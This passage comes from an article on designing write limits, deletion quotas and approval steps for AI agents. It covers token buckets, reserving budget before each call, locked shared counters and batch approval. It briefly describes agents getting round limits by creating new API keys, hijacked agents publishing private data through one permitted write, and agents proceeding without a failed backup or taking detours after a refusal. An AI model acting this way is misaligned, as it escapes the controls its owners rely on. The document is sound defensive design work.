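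The daily quota blocks further changes after 18 minutes, when the agent has used 200 permits. This protects the remaining records until the quota renews the next day, even if nobody has noticed the problem. At 200 changes a day, an agent could have made 11,600 changes in the 58 days before OpenAI found the Medicare breach. A long task therefore also needs a total limit that never renews.

Restarting the agent should not renew that total either. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the amount of text that AI models process. Each part of a task gets one budget, and the agent cannot get another by retrying or using a new identity. To recover from a failure, it draws on a separate pool that is shared across the whole task and never refilled. A deletion quota could work the same way.

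To apply one allowance across several sessions, the service must be able to identify which sessions belong together. If it counts by API key, an agent that can create keys can multiply its allowance. Counting by customer account prevents this, but a runaway agent could then use up the allowance that the customer's other software needs. One allowance shared by all of a customer's agents, separate from the allowance for its other software, would avoid both problems.

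### Setting the limit from the time to notice

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends rate limits in its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* so that monitoring is more likely to find harmful actions before they do serious damage. It lists rate limits among the measures that reduce damage but do not prevent it.

The token bucket formula can turn this advice into a number. If a company can tolerate D wrong changes and needs time T to notice and halt them, the refill rate should be no higher than:

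q = (D − b) ÷ T

Suppose the company can tolerate 500 wrong changes, and the bucket holds 20 permits, each good for one change. If somebody checks the logs every eight hours and can halt the agent at once, the bucket can refill at up to one permit a minute. If a monitoring program can halt the agent within ten minutes, the bucket can refill at up to 48 permits a minute. Better monitoring therefore lets the company run a faster agent at the same risk. If nobody is monitoring the agent, any refill rate above zero will eventually allow more than 500 wrong changes.

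In *Designing Send Limits for AI Agents*, Muhammad describes a simpler limit, a daily sending cap on the email accounts that Nylas provides for agents. On the free plan, each account can send up to 200 messages a day. Paid plans have no daily cap by default, so the busiest agents may have no cap unless their owners set one.

Muhammad suggests a cap of about twice the agent's busiest recent day. For a prototype deployed on a Friday afternoon, Muhammad suggests 20 messages a day, which would limit a faulty agent to 60 by Sunday night. The cap applies to each account separately, so a company with 50 such accounts could still send 1,000 unwanted messages a day.

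Nylas also pauses an account if 10% of its recent messages bounce because the address does not exist, or if recipients report 0.5% of them as spam. For an account with 200 recent messages, one spam report is enough to trigger a pause. The account stays paused until the customer shows Nylas's support staff the cause and the fix.

These alarms measure signs of harm instead of speed, so they can catch an agent that sends slowly. But complaints arrive late, and some email providers do not pass them on. An agent that sends one confidential file to the wrong customer will probably trigger neither alarm.

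### Reserving before acting

A limit can also fail if the program enforcing it updates its count only after each request. An agent with a quota of 50 deletions could then delete 10,000 records in one request before the program refused the next.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) studied the same problem in spending on AI models. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from public bug reports. In one case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Khan also tested five existing methods for limiting agents on an agent that was stuck in a loop of retries and had a budget of two cents. Khan ran the test 30 times with each method, and every run went over budget. Some of the methods limited the number of steps instead of the cost. Others tracked the cost but checked it only after each call, so they let one call too many through.

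Khan's own program estimated the highest likely cost of a call, set that amount aside and refused the call if the budget could not cover it. It stayed within budget in all 30 runs. In a test with a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same estimates did equally well, so reserving part of the budget before each call does not require complicated software.

Parallel sessions make counting harder. Suppose 100 deletions remain in a shared quota and two sessions each try to delete 80 records. If both read the count before either updates it, both pass the check and together they delete 160 records. Khan tested this kind of conflict with agents that shared a budget. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but never with a locked counter, which only one agent can use at a time.

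A write limit for deletions could follow the same procedure:

1. Count the records that the request would delete.
2. Lock the shared allowance and subtract that number, or refuse the request if too little remains.
3. Carry out the deletion.
4. Return any part of the reservation that the deletion did not use.

If a request times out and nobody can tell whether it worked, the service should still count it in full against the agent's limit. Khan's program also counts failed calls in full.

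A system can count deletions in advance more exactly than it can estimate AI spending, for which Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost to be safe. A database can delete the rows provisionally, count them and then cancel the deletion. GitHub's system also gets an exact count because it has the agent's whole list of requests before it makes the first write.

Khan measured spending, and Chen and colleagues measured the text that models processed. Capping either does little to limit damage, since a short, cheap request can delete a whole database. Neither study compared the damage agents do with and without a write limit, and the database experiment by Kaya and colleagues did not include a row cap. The closest comparison is the test of networks with and without the virus throttle, but it involved worms instead of agents.

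The maximum losses in the token bucket table follow from arithmetic and need no experiment, as long as the service enforces the limit on every route. An experiment could measure how often agents find a route the limit does not cover and how much useful work the limit blocks.

### The cost to legitimate work

At a limit of ten changes a minute, 10,000 legitimate changes take nearly 17 hours, and with a quota of 200 a day they take 50 days. An owner in a hurry may raise the limit for everything the agent does, then forget to lower it.

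GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated project maintenance, advises owners to match an agent's output to the time people have to review it. This makes sense for proposed code changes, which people have to read, but it is a poor fit for adding a country code to 10,000 phone numbers, where every change follows the same rule.

An owner can keep the low limit for everyday work and approve large jobs separately. To change the phone numbers, the agent would submit the job instead of carrying it out. The service would save the exact list of records, so the job could not grow after approval. It should count the records itself, because the agent may be wrong about what its request covers. It would then show a person the total and some examples of the old and new numbers. Once the person approved, the service would make only those changes, at full speed. GitHub's staged mode and manual review already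 provide similar previews and approvals for its own writes.

Human approval can fail because users who see too many requests approve them by reflex, a problem that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls "approval fatigue". The paper offers a design for reducing the problem but does not measure it. In this design, the system automatically blocks forbidden actions and allows low-risk ones, so a person decides only on the rest. Grouping 10,000 changes into one job also helps, because the person makes one decision instead of thousands.

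A reviewer who spent five seconds on each of 10,000 records would need almost 14 hours, which saves little time compared with the rate limit. Checking a random sample is faster, but the chance of catching a mistake depends on how common mistakes are. About 87% of the deletions by the faulty cleanup script hit live files, so a sample of five would almost certainly have included a live file. If only 1% of the changes are wrong, a sample of five has a 5% chance of including a mistake, and the reviewer would have to check about 300 records for a 95% chance.

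Checking the total takes only a moment and would have exposed the faulty cleanup script. It does not help when the agent has picked the wrong records but the total is still correct.

### Harm that a write limit misses

A quota that allows even one deletion cannot stop a single disastrous request like the one at PocketOS, so it does not replace delayed deletion.

An agent can also write harmful content without exceeding a write limit. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent may write something that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation. For example, a single comment could tell a project's users to install an unsafe program, and a lower limit on comments would not make that comment less dangerous.

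Write limits also do not protect data that an agent has already read. In *Rethinking API Access in the Age of AI Agents*, Sechrist points out that services introduced rate limits to manage load, not to control how a model uses the data it receives. Sechrist proposes labelling data to show whether a model may reuse it, but a hijacked agent could ignore the labels. Sechrist also suggests restricting the fields that each agent can read, which is a stronger protection. The article appears on the blog of WunderGraph, which makes software for controlling API access.

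One permitted write can reveal much of that data. In GitHub's system, a new issue can contain 65,000 characters of text and, by default, up to ten attachments of one megabyte each, so a hijacked agent could publish a long private document without exceeding the limit of one issue per run. GitHub therefore removes secrets it recognizes from the text, and by default it restricts data flow from private projects to public places.

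An agent may also look for another way to finish its task after a refusal. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that when a protective step such as a backup fails, some agents carry on without it. GitHub's agent has little opportunity to get around the limit on new issues, because it has already exited when the writing program counts its requests and it never had permission to write to the project directly.
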